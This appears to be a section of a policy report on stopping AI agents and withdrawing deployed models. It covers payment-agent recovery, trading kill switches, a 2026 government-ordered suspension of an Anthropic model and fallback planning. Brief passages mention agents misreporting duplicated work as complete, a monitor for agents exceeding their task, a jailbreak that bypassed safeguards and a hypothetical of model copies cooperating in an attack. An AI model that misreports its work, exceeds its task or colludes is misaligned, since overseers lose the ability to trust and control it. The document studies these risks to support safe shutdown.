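Server software commonly handles an ordinary stop in two steps. The operating system first sends the program a signal to exit, and a well-written program then takes no new work, finishes its current step and saves its state. If the program is still running after a grace period, the system kills it. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on many servers, sets this period to 30 seconds by default. An agent can easily need longer, because a single reply from the model may take minutes. The deployer should therefore set the grace period to fit the longest step that has to finish.

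A checkpoint is a saved copy of a program's progress from which it can resume. Checkpoints work well for calculations but are risky for actions. If a payment agent saves a checkpoint after every 25 payments and halts after payment 120, its last checkpoint covers only the first 100. Restarting from there sends payments 101 to 120 again, even though the bank has already recorded them.

A write-ahead log helps the operator work out which actions a program completed before it was stopped. The program records each action before attempting it, and the result afterwards. If an entry has no result, the action may or may not have happened, and the operator has to check by other means. The program should keep the log on a separate machine, where neither a power cut nor the program itself can damage it.

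An idempotency key prevents a repeated request from taking effect twice. The sender attaches a unique label to the request, and if the same label arrives again, the service returns the original result without repeating the action. The payment company Stripe also rejects a repeated key if the details of the request have changed. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) copied this rule for an experiment. The program should create the key before the first attempt, for example from the batch and invoice numbers, and keep it for every retry, because the service would treat a retry with a new key as a new payment.

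Some steps have no such protection, and the operator may have to correct them later with a compensating action, which cancels the effect of a completed step, such as by refunding a payment. This may not reverse every consequence, because a customer who was charged twice may already be overdrawn when the refund arrives. Li therefore counts a double charge as a failure even if the agent refunds it. A compensating action can also be interrupted halfway, which leaves the operator with a second step whose outcome is uncertain.

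*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) sorts the effects of tools into reversible, compensatable and irreversible ones. Sending a confidential file to the wrong person, for example, is irreversible. A good design puts irreversible steps as late as possible. A payment agent with 200 invoices can check them all, reserve the money and get approval before it sends any payment, so that stopping it during most of its running time only means repeating the preparation.

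A warning is also much more useful before an agent does something irreversible than afterwards. Dhodapkar and Pishori, whose work Perez cites, tested a simple monitor for agents that gradually drift beyond their task. It caught about 95 percent of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance. That gives a person time to intervene if each step takes a minute, but an agent that takes a step every second needs an automatic stop.

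### Why checking the records may not be enough

Li proves that no rule that relies on checking the bank's records before resending an unconfirmed payment can be safe unless there is a limit on how long a request may stay in transit.

Suppose that a payment request times out, and consider two possibilities. In one, the request was lost and will never take effect. In the other, it is still in transit and will take effect after a delay δ. Until then the bank's records look exactly the same in both cases. If the agent is to complete the task in the first case, it must send the payment again within some time T. But it has the same information in the second case, so it sends the payment again there too. If the records lag behind events by λ, the supplier is paid twice whenever

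δ > T + λ.

A known limit on the delay solves the problem. If no request can take more than 10 minutes and the records lag by 3 minutes, the agent can wait 13 minutes after sending the request and then trust the records. Few services publish such a limit, according to Li. Idempotency keys solve the problem without such a limit. The agent resends the request with the same key until it gets an answer, and the service carries out the request only once, however many copies arrive.

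### An agent halted after 120 of 200 payments

In a hypothetical case, an operator halts an agent after it has sent 120 of 200 payments. The log contains confirmations for 110 of them. The other ten are all among the last 20 sent. The bank's records list seven of those ten as paid and do not include the other three. Two of the three are still in transit and one is lost, but the operator does not know this. The outcome depends on how the operator restarts the batch.

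| What the operator does before continuing with payment 121 | Paid twice | Never paid |
|---|---|---|
| Starts again from payment 1 | 119 | 0 |
| Starts from the checkpoint after payment 100 | 19 | 0 |
| Resends nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Resends all ten unconfirmed payments | 9 | 0 |
| Resends the three that the bank does not list | 2 | 0 |
| Waits until the bank confirms that nothing is in transit, then resends what is missing | 0 | 0 |
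| Resends all ten with their original keys | 0 | 0 |

A careful person would probably resend the three payments that the bank doesn't list, but doing so pays two suppliers twice. Before restarting, the operator should make the following checks.

1. Confirm that the agent has really stopped. A second copy, a retry queue or a scheduled job may still be sending payments.
2. Compare the log with the bank's records for all 120 payments. A network fault can deliver a request twice without causing any error, so even a confirmed payment may have gone out twice.
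3. Resolve the ten unconfirmed payments, using the original keys if the bank accepts them. Some services delete keys after 24 hours, so a batch halted on Friday may have lost this protection by Monday.
4. Recover any duplicates with refunds, and record each refund before requesting it.
5. Check that the remaining 80 payments are still due. Somebody may have paid an urgent one by hand during the stop, or an approval may have expired.
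6. Restart with a list of exactly what remains, and watch the first few payments before letting the rest go.

The agent's own report cannot replace these checks. When agents in Li's tests had duplicated something, they described the task as completed 90 percent of the time.

### Experiments on recovery and undo

Most experiments in this area interrupt the connection between an agent and a tool, not the agent itself. They are still relevant because an operator who shuts down an agent in the middle of a request faces the same uncertainty about whether the request was carried out.

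Li ran nine recent models through 25,930 simulated tasks involving charges, emails, software releases and similar actions, and injected faults into the tools. When a request had taken effect but the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5 percent of cases, because they checked first. When the request was still in transit, they duplicated it in 56 percent of cases because they checked, found nothing and tried again, as the mathematical argument predicts. When the network delivered a request twice, the duplication rate was 74 percent.

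Changing the tools helped much more with these harder faults than using a better model did. Li repeated the tests on four of the models, using tools that accepted idempotency keys for every action that would do harm if repeated.

| Fault | Duplicates with the original tools | Duplicates with keys available |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation lost | 9% | 4% |
| Server reports an error although the action succeeded | 21% | 6% |
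| Request still in transit | 61% | 9% |
| Batch stops halfway | 25% | 0% |
| Request delivered twice | 74% | 7% |

The agents attached keys in 98 percent of cases without extra prompting. When a request was in transit, reusing the original key never produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first attempt without a key or made up a new one for the retry. This is a good reason to let the program assign the keys.

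Waiting was less reliable. When requests always arrived after 90 seconds, waiting 60 seconds before checking got 43 percent of tasks exactly right, and waiting 120 seconds got 99 percent. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour got only 84 percent. An operator who restarts an agent the next morning is better placed than these agents were, because every request in the simulation would have arrived by then.

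Agents also did better with no records to check than with records that could mislead them. They duplicated 13 percent of the actions they couldn't check, compared with about 30 percent of those they could check but that had no key. Without records, they usually asked the simulated operator, who knew the truth. A real operator would often know less, so the 13 percent is probably too low. All of Li's figures come from faults that the test caused deliberately, so they don't show how often such faults happen in practice.

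Sah and colleagues ran each task twice, once normally and once with a lost confirmation. In the main study, the agents completed 83.5 percent of tasks in normal conditions, but recovered in only 46.7 percent of those when the confirmation was lost. The study used two small, older Llama models and fixed recovery rules, one of which just retried the action, so the recovery figure is too low for a careful modern agent. Newer commercial models showed the same kind of gap in tests.

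Results varied widely between tools. In the three tasks whose services recognised idempotency keys, recovery with keys was perfect. In five tasks whose services had no protection against repeats, simple retrying caused a duplicate in all 400 trials. A log kept only by the agent hardly helped, because the agent could not ask the service what had happened. Recovery was 43.9 percent with the log and 42.8 percent with simple retrying. A write-ahead log narrows down which actions are uncertain, but someone must still be able to check them from outside.

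Another approach is to use transactions, in which the system holds back a group of changes until all are ready, then applies or discards them together. *Cordon* (2026) uses this method for agents that use tools. In 15 trials with scripted failures, discarding the changes to files took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, so stopping an agent takes little time until the transaction commits. Some configurations also reduced the text the models processed by about a quarter, because they cut off unsafe runs earlier. But the method only works for changes that the system can hold back or undo, which excludes a payment that has already reached another bank.

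Researchers have also begun to test how the models themselves handle interruptions. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) tested five families of models on four tasks, either cutting their reasoning short or changing the problem partway through. Models that did well without interruptions did not always do well when interrupted. Three failures accounted for much of the decline: unfinished reasoning spilled into the answer, models under time pressure stopped reasoning altogether, and models given correct new information treated it as possibly wrong. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models as agents working on websites, with users who added to, revised or withdrew a request in the middle of a task. Withdrawing a request is the closest of these to a stop, since the agent may have to reverse steps it has already taken. These results suggest that even a capable agent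 may not write a reliable handover note when interrupted, so it is safer for the program to keep the record throughout the task.

### Kill functions in automated trading

Automated trading firms faced these problems years before language-model agents existed. The EU's detailed rules for them, known as RTS 6, have applied since January 2018. Article 12 requires a firm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, so it can stop one faulty algorithm without cancelling every order.

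A firm can withdraw an unexecuted order because nobody has accepted its offer to buy or sell. Once someone accepts, the firm has a contract it can't cancel alone. The resulting position, such as a holding of shares, gains or loses value as the price moves until the firm closes it with a new trade at the current market price. Selling a large holding quickly can push that price down.

Cancelling orders can increase the firm's risk, even when the kill function works correctly. Suppose an algorithm has bought shares worth €2 million and is selling futures of the same value to protect against a fall in price. Someone uses the kill function after the algorithm has sold €600,000 of the futures. This cancels the remaining sell orders and leaves €1.4 million of shares unprotected, which would lose €42,000 if the market fell by 3 percent. A trader now has to decide quickly whether to sell the shares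 or finish the hedge by hand.

A firm should block new orders before cancelling the old ones, because an algorithm that is still running may replace the cancelled orders. An order may also trade while its cancellation is on the way to the trading venue, so the firm has to compare its records with the venue's afterwards.

Article 14 of RTS 6 requires firms to have continuity plans that include other ways to manage outstanding orders and positions, and to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions. Article 15 requires a limit on how many times a strategy can repeat before the system disables it until a person turns it back on. This limit is useful because it can stop a faulty strategy before anyone understands the fault.

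### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, staff at the US trading firm Knight Capital tried to fix a faulty system by removing its newest code, but this made the fault worse. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in an October 2013 order.

Knight used an automated router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had written new code for the router because the New York Stock Exchange was launching a programme for retail investors' orders that day. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused the flag (a marker in each order) that had once switched Power Peg on.

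Power Peg was supposed to stop sending small orders when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted completed shares and did not retest Power Peg. If anything switched it on after that, it would keep sending orders even when the customer's order was complete.

In the days before the launch, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and no one checked the work. When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and began flooding the market with orders.

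Knight's technology staff looked for the cause while the router went on trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, and the old code left on those servers responded to it by starting Power Peg, so the fault spread from one server to all eight.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74. Closing these positions cost it more than $460 million. If Knight had stopped the router after five minutes, it would still have had positions to close, but they would probably have been far smaller.

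Several safeguards could have limited the damage. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The account that collected the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any automatic control. Knight also had no procedure for such an incident, so staff tried to diagnose the fault in a live market.

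Restoring the previous version is a standard and often effective response to a bad software release. It failed here because the earlier version was safe only as long as no order carried the flag. Knight should have cut off the router's access to the exchanges before looking for the cause. The same danger arises when developers restore an older version of an AI agent while tasks written for the newer one are still waiting. They should hold those tasks until they have checked that the older version interprets them correctly.

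## Withdrawing a system that services and people depend on

A deployer can reserve tasks for an older version only if it still has one to run. Most deployers rent their language model from a provider, which can end access for everyone using the model within hours. Those deployers must then all switch at once to some other way of keeping their services running.

### How dependence builds up

Firms usually come to depend on a model through small decisions. A firm might use one to draft replies to customers, then connect it to its records, and later drop the templates its staff used before. Its software suppliers may add features that call the same model. Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, describes an accountancy practice whose agent enters new clients in the billing system, runs compliance checks and sends out contracts. The practice might cope without the agent for a few days,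 but losing it for weeks or months could be disastrous.

Some models are used by far more applications than others. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) examined 3,859 applications and the 2,975 models they use directly. About 69 percent of the models were used by a single application, while the two most widely shared were used by 64 and 60. Developers can download many such models and keep their copies if the publisher withdraws the original. If a model runs only on the provider's servers, its users have no copy to fall back on when the provider withdraws it.

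Sharing a model makes services fail at the same time, even if each service is as reliable as before. Suppose that 100 services are each unavailable 1 percent of the time. On average, one is down at any moment, whether or not they share a model. If they fail independently, the chance that ten or more are down together is less than one in a million. If every failure comes from one shared model, all 100 are down together 1 percent of the time. A hospital that loses one supplier can often turn to another, but not if both relied on the same model.

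Alternative providers may also have too little spare capacity. If three providers of equal size each run at 80 percent of capacity and one stops, each of the other two has 20 percent of its capacity to spare, so together they can take on only half of the displaced work. The rest has to wait, even if customers planned well for switching.

Providers often deal with short failures. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, analysed 156 serious incidents in Microsoft's language-model services. Automatic systems detected about 74 percent of them, and about 28 percent needed an urgent software fix. Staff resolved many of the others by sending requests to different machines or adding capacity. These remedies work because another copy of the model is still running, but a withdrawal removes every copy at once.

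### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had found a way past some of the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national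 security threat without giving details.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives 5:21 p.m. as the time the formal order arrived. Both models were still available then. The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. It threatened civil and criminal penalties, as News Times (2026) reported from a copy seen by Bloomberg News. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after Anthropic received the letter. Its customers had practically no notice.

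The order did not bar Americans from using the models, but they lost access because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including some Anthropic employees. A single American business account may also serve staff of a dozen nationalities.

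EU trading firms keep records that let them stop one algorithm and leave the rest running. Anthropic had no equivalent records, so a partial ban became a complete withdrawal. It is unclear whether the company should have prepared for this, because collecting proof of citizenship from hundreds of millions of people would seriously reduce their privacy, and the US government had never before used export controls to pull a commercial AI product off the market.

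### What the withdrawal disrupted

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that developers found automated work frozen mid-task and that companies hurried to replace Fable 5 with rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) describes the most specific claim of business harm. Legion, a Californian legal software company whose Canadian developers work from Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the order, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". This is a litigant's allegation rather than a measured loss.

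No published evidence shows that the withdrawal injured anyone, disabled a safety function or interrupted critical infrastructure. This is weak reassurance about future withdrawals, because Anthropic's other models kept running and Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations can have rebuilt an essential process around it. Removing a model that hospitals or utilities had used for two years would be a much harder test of whether a withdrawal can be done safely.

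Even so, the episode made foreign governments worry about relying on American models. Info-Tech Research Group reports that French President Emmanuel Macron warned that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be switched off at any moment. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney called the episode a lesson in overreliance. Hosting a model in a domestic data centre would not solve the problem by itself, as Mondaq's article points out, because the provider can still connect to it and shut the service down.

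Customers' contracts also give them little protection. Anthropic's standard terms, which the article quotes, allow it to suspend a service that the law prohibits, and they exclude liability for the resulting losses. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms, but compensation would not have kept its service running that Friday night.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

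Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Nolan (2026) lists the reasons news organisations reported at the time: Amazon's warning and fears about unauthorised Chinese access and cyberattacks. Officials also complained that Anthropic had not taken the matter seriously, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). One source familiar with the government's thinking said the government would not have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

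Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave the official explanation in July, when he answered questions from a House committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. Other departments had not reviewed the order, and Kessler said no review was necessary.

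Anthropic objected that the evidence did not justify a recall. The reported technique was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. According to Anthropic, it essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which is ordinary defensive work. The company later tested other models on the same material, and several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

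Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It argued that if every provider had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop, because no provider can yet prevent every jailbreak.

The Commerce Department's legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, but restricted foreign nationals from all countries. Treating access to a model as an export is also questionable, since users receive the model's answers but not the model itself. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers. According to the essay, that is probably not sufficient, because existing export rules do not count potential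 access to a technology as its release.

Anthropic has the better published case on the technical question. Its tests are specific, and Katie Moussouris, a security expert it shared Amazon's report with, also thought the government's response was disproportionate. But Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in the answer, and the government did not publish its evaluation. Outsiders therefore can't estimate how much harm Fable 5 would have done in, say, another two days of service, so they can't judge whether the stop had to be immediate.

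### The return

On 18 June, four members of Congress asked the Commerce Department what criteria it would use to restore access and who would decide, in a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Customers lacked this information too. Without criteria or a date, a firm has to guess whether to wait, as it might for a two-day outage, or rebuild its software around another model, as it would for a three-month one.

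The models returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the withdrawal. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to re-enable it on those platforms. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the settlement a fragile truce.

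Fable 5 behaved slightly differently after the suspension. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding. The software sent blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. A coding agent that had passed a deployer's tests on 11 June might therefore fail them on 1 July. When a suspended system returns in modified form, deployers need to test again before they resume important work.

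### The case for safe fallback rules

One proposal would require deployers and providers to prepare for such a withdrawal. Under a safe fallback rule, a deployer could use an AI system for an important task only if the deployer could switch it off quickly without serious damage to that task. The fallback might be an older model, ordinary software or trained staff. Hospitals already have to keep backup power for a similar reason.

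Suppose, for example, that many companies use one model to watch their networks for intruders, and the provider receives credible reports that copies of the model are cooperating to launch an attack. The provider warns its customers and immediately sends their requests to an older model, with instructions rewritten to suit it. The provider also blocks suspicious requests more strictly, and the customers call in human analysts. The provider and customers have all rehearsed these steps. Once engineers have found and fixed the fault, the provider restores the newer model.

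The main reason to have a fallback is that it makes it easier to stop a dangerous system in time. In the earlier example, a controlled stop caused 21 units of harm and an immediate stop caused 30. If a tested fallback reduced the harm from an immediate stop to 8, the operator could cut the system off at once. A fallback can also restore Carey and Everitt's caution condition, which requires that shutting a system down not leave people worse off on average.

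Companies may not buy enough fallback protection voluntarily. Suppose a fallback costs a company €50,000 a year and would prevent a €300,000 loss from a withdrawal that happens once in ten years. The company's expected loss without it is €30,000 a year, so the fallback isn't worth the money to the company. If the same withdrawal would also cost customers and the public €400,000, the total expected loss is €70,000 a year and the fallback is worth having. A rule would make the company take other people's losses into account.

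Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to plan how to leave a technology supplier that supports a critical function without disrupting their business. The Act covers technology suppliers of all kinds and includes little about what makes an AI model hard to replace, but it shows that regulators can write and enforce this type of rule.

ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals in which 79 percent of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. The survey is by Kiteworks, a software company that sells security products and so benefits from alarming figures. A security executive quoted in the article expects smaller companies to be the most exposed, because they are more likely to depend on the same few models.

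### Costs, and backups that share a weakness

The most obvious objection to keeping a second system is the expense. A deployer has to pay for the system, adapt prompts and tools to it, and test both systems whenever either changes. Some of this work is wasted if nothing goes wrong. The expense is easiest to justify where a failure could injure people or spread to other organisations. Users of something like a homework tutor can wait a day, so a rule that treated both cases alike would mostly produce paperwork.

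A substitute model may also do the job badly. After the June withdrawal, the consultancy Gartner advised customers not to rely on Anthropic's automatic fallback to weaker models, but to decide for each task whether an approved alternative was good enough and to pause work that could not tolerate lower quality or different safety behaviour. This is sound advice, because a weaker model that keeps approving payments may do more damage than stopping the payments would. Gartner also recommended ranking every affected process by how critical it is, how independently it runs, how reversible its effects are and how much it depends on the model. A firm could do this just as easily before a withdrawal.

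The most serious technical objection is that a backup can share the weakness that made the main system fail. If each system fails 1 percent of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together 0.01 percent of the time. But if the backup fails in 30 percent of the cases where the main system does, both fail together 0.3 percent of the time, which is 30 times as often.

There is evidence that language models share weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in one large set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Errors were more similar between models that came from the same company or had the same basic design, and between more accurate models. Choosing the two best models as main system and backup may therefore give less protection than it seems to. These results come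 from test questions, so they do not show how often two models would share a dangerous fault in operation.

Withdrawing an AI system poses a greater risk to society than to any one firm when many organizations share it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that failures may become correlated if essential institutions rely on the same models or infrastructure. If every hospital has the same backup model, one flaw in that model affects them all when they switch to it.

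Which fallback is adequate therefore depends on the event it has to survive.

| Fallback | Provider withdraws one model | Provider shuts down entirely | Models share a flaw | Internet connection fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the same model | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Older model from the same provider | Works | Fails | Doubtful | Fails |
| Model from another provider | Works | Works | Doubtful | Fails |
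| Downloaded model on the deployer's own machines | Works | Works | Doubtful | Works |
| Fixed rules or trained staff | Works | Works | Works | Works if records are available locally |

The June order affected only two models, so an older Claude model was a usable fallback for many tasks. That fallback would have been useless if the order had covered all of Anthropic's models. Trained staff remain available in every event in the table, but they are slow and expensive, and the colonoscopy studies give some reason to fear that they may get out of practice.

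If stopping a model becomes less disruptive, governments may also do it more readily and on thinner evidence. That is a real drawback, but clear legal conditions for a shutdown would restrain officials better than keeping systems dangerous to switch off. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would at least have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, as Perez notes.

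Nobody has tried a safe fallback rule for AI on a large scale, so its benefits are unproven. The case for one is strong in tasks where people could be hurt, provided the deployer rehearses the switch. This means turning the main model off completely for a few hours, so that it can't help the fallback pass the test. At Lac-Mégantic, the air brakes were left on during the hand brake test and helped the train pass it.

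### When a data centre drops off the grid

A large AI shutdown also has an effect on the electricity supply. A grid has to match generation to demand from moment to moment. If a large customer suddenly stops drawing power, the generators briefly produce too much, and the grid's frequency and voltage rise. In the first instant, before any control reacts, the frequency changes at a rate of

normal frequency × lost load / (2 × energy stored in the spinning generators).

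Disconnecting the same data centres is much more dangerous to a small grid than to a large one, because the frequency rises faster when the generators store less energy. On a hypothetical 60 Hz grid whose generators store 150,000 megawatt-seconds, losing 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand makes the frequency rise by 60 × 1,500 / (2 × 150,000) = 0.3 Hz per second. On a grid that stores ten times as much, the rate is 0.03 Hz per second.

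A loss of this size happened on the evening of 10 July 2024 in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, published a review of the event in January 2025. A surge protector failed on a 230-kilovolt power line, and automatic equipment tried several times to restore the line, causing six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, and the grid's protection cleared all of them correctly.

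Each short circuit made the voltage dip, and the data centres' own equipment switched them to backup power. After three disturbances within a minute, some of these systems stay on backup until someone reconnects them by hand. About 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared from the grid almost at once, though the utility had not disconnected any of them. Frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz because the eastern grid is so large. Voltage was the greater concern. It reached about 7 percent above normal, and operators had to switch off equipment that was supporting it. There was no blackout, but reconnecting the data centres took hours.

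The event was not an AI shutdown, and the computers kept working, but lost demand affects the grid whatever the cause. Halting the software could have a similar effect because idle processors draw much less power than busy ones. An order that stopped a model in many data centres in the same minute could remove a great deal of demand, although nobody has yet reported a disturbance from such an order.

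Reducing demand gradually avoids most of this danger. At 50 megawatts a minute, removing 1,500 megawatts would take half an hour, which gives generators time to reduce their output. Half an hour is too long to leave a dangerous AI system running, but the operator can cut the system's network access and credentials immediately, then switch the processors to harmless calculations and reduce their power gradually. This requires preparation and an agreement with the grid operator on how fast demand may fall.

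Grid rules have begun to change. In September 2025, NERC issued an alert recommending that utilities study how large loads behave during disturbances and set technical requirements before connecting them. Utilities had to respond to the alert but did not have to follow its advice. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, has proposed requiring large electronic loads to stay connected through brief voltage dips. A 2025 Texas law also requires big new customers, generally those of 75 megawatts or more, to be ready to reduce their demand when the grid is about to run short. This protects the grid, but an AI service may lose computing power during an electricity shortage, when hospitals and emergency services are under strain.

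### People who rely on a system directly

A person may depend on an AI system that no other supplier can replace. One example is a brain implant made by the US company NeuroVista. In an Australian trial that began in 2010, surgeons placed electrodes on the brains of 15 people whose epilepsy did not respond to drugs. Software trained on each patient's brain activity estimated the risk of a seizure, and a handheld device showed the risk as a coloured light. The estimates were good enough to switch on the warnings for 11 of the 15 patients.

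One of the patients, Rita Leggett, could take medication when the light showed a high risk, and for the first time felt safe going out alone. When the company ran out of money, the participants had to have their implants removed. Leggett offered to buy hers, and she and her husband were willing to mortgage their house again, but she had to give it up, the last participant to do so. Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, who interviewed her for a paper published in 2023, describe her lasting grief and her sense that she had lost part of herself. They argue that removing such a device against a person's will may violate that person's human rights.

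This is one patient's experience, and other participants reacted differently. Leaving the implant in place was not clearly safe either, because it could cause an infection or need repairs that no company would provide. The better time to prevent the harm was before the operation. A sponsor could set aside money for continued support before the trial began. For example, if support cost €5,000 per patient per year, supporting 15 patients for ten years would cost €750,000. Without such a fund, doctors should tell volunteers plainly that they may lose a device that works.

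Companion chatbots are much easier to replace physically, but some users treat a change of model as the loss of a particular companion. In February 2023 the app Replika removed erotic role play. De Freitas and colleagues found more signs of mourning in users' online posts after the change than before it. In their surveys and experiments, people who felt that the companion's identity had changed reported a greater sense of loss. The posts describe a real event, but they come only from people who chose to write. The experiments allow better comparisons, though they rely partly on imagined losses.

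Jaime Banks surveyed 58 users of the companion app Soulmate about its complete shutdown in September 2023. Some described something close to bereavement, while others were fairly indifferent. Several tried to rebuild their companion on another service. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how common serious distress was or how long it lasted.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users within days after many protested. Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the protest. Some writers had built their work around the model, and others had become attached to it as a companion. Posts that complained about losing the choice were more likely to frame the removal as a matter of users' rights. This suggests that how a company withdraws a model affects how people react, although the sample leaves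 out everyone who did not mind.

None of these studies establishes that retiring a chat model causes lasting psychological harm. Keeping one running can also do harm. Several families have sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o encouraged their relatives' suicides. A provider that has good reason to think a model is dangerous should not keep it running just because some users love it. The provider can still warn users before shutting it down, let them save their conversations and direct those in distress to help.

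### How much notice users get

Providers' ordinary notice periods are much longer than the notice in June. As of early 2026, Anthropic promised customers at least 60 days before it retired a publicly released model. Microsoft gave at least 60 days for established models on its Azure cloud and 30 for previews, while Amazon's Bedrock service promised at least six months. People who use a chatbot directly often get less. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, which is several hundred thousand people given ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

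| Withdrawal | Notice |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Practically none |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | About two weeks |
| Anthropic's ordinary retirements | At least 60 days |
| Established models on Microsoft Azure | At least 60 days |
| Models on Amazon Bedrock | At least six months |

Sixty days is enough if

time to find every use of the model + time to adapt a replacement + time to test it < notice period.

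A small firm with one chatbot can probably manage this. A hospital would need 17 weeks, or about four months, if it took three weeks to find every use, six to adapt a replacement and eight to test it. It should negotiate a longer period or keep a tested replacement ready. An ordinary notice period doesn't help when a government orders an immediate stop. The Pentagon, by contrast, gave itself months to phase out Claude after a separate dispute with Anthropic.

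Chinese rules on human-like AI require providers to notify users before a service ends and to set security requirements for its termination in advance, Perez reports. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop the service and keep the records. The rules apply to services for the public in China that imitate human personality and communication to provide continuous emotional interaction (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). China's cyberspace regulator and four other government bodies published them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*).

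The Chinese duty is a sensible minimum, since a person attached to a companion needs time to save conversations and make other arrangements. But it applies only when a service ends, and users may lose what they valued while the service continues. Replika stayed open when it changed its companions in 2023, and so did ChatGPT when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o. To cover such cases, the rule would also have to require notice of major changes to a companion's model or behaviour, with an exception for urgent safety fixes.

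## Who must or may order a stop

A company may stop an AI system by choice, because the law requires it, or because an official orders it. Laws use three legal mechanisms for this, which people often group together under the term "kill switch".

- A duty to build in a stop: the provider must design the system so that someone can halt it.
- A duty to use the stop: the provider or deployer must halt the system in certain circumstances.
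- A public power: an authority may order someone to halt it.

Each measure is weak without the others. A factory may have a stop button that nobody is required to press, and an inspector may order a halt that the machine cannot carry out safely.

Few laws contain any of the three. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of the seven, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a running system. The other four require stopping a service or a particular use. The survey excludes rules for single industries, such as California's powers over robotaxi permits.

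### The EU AI Act

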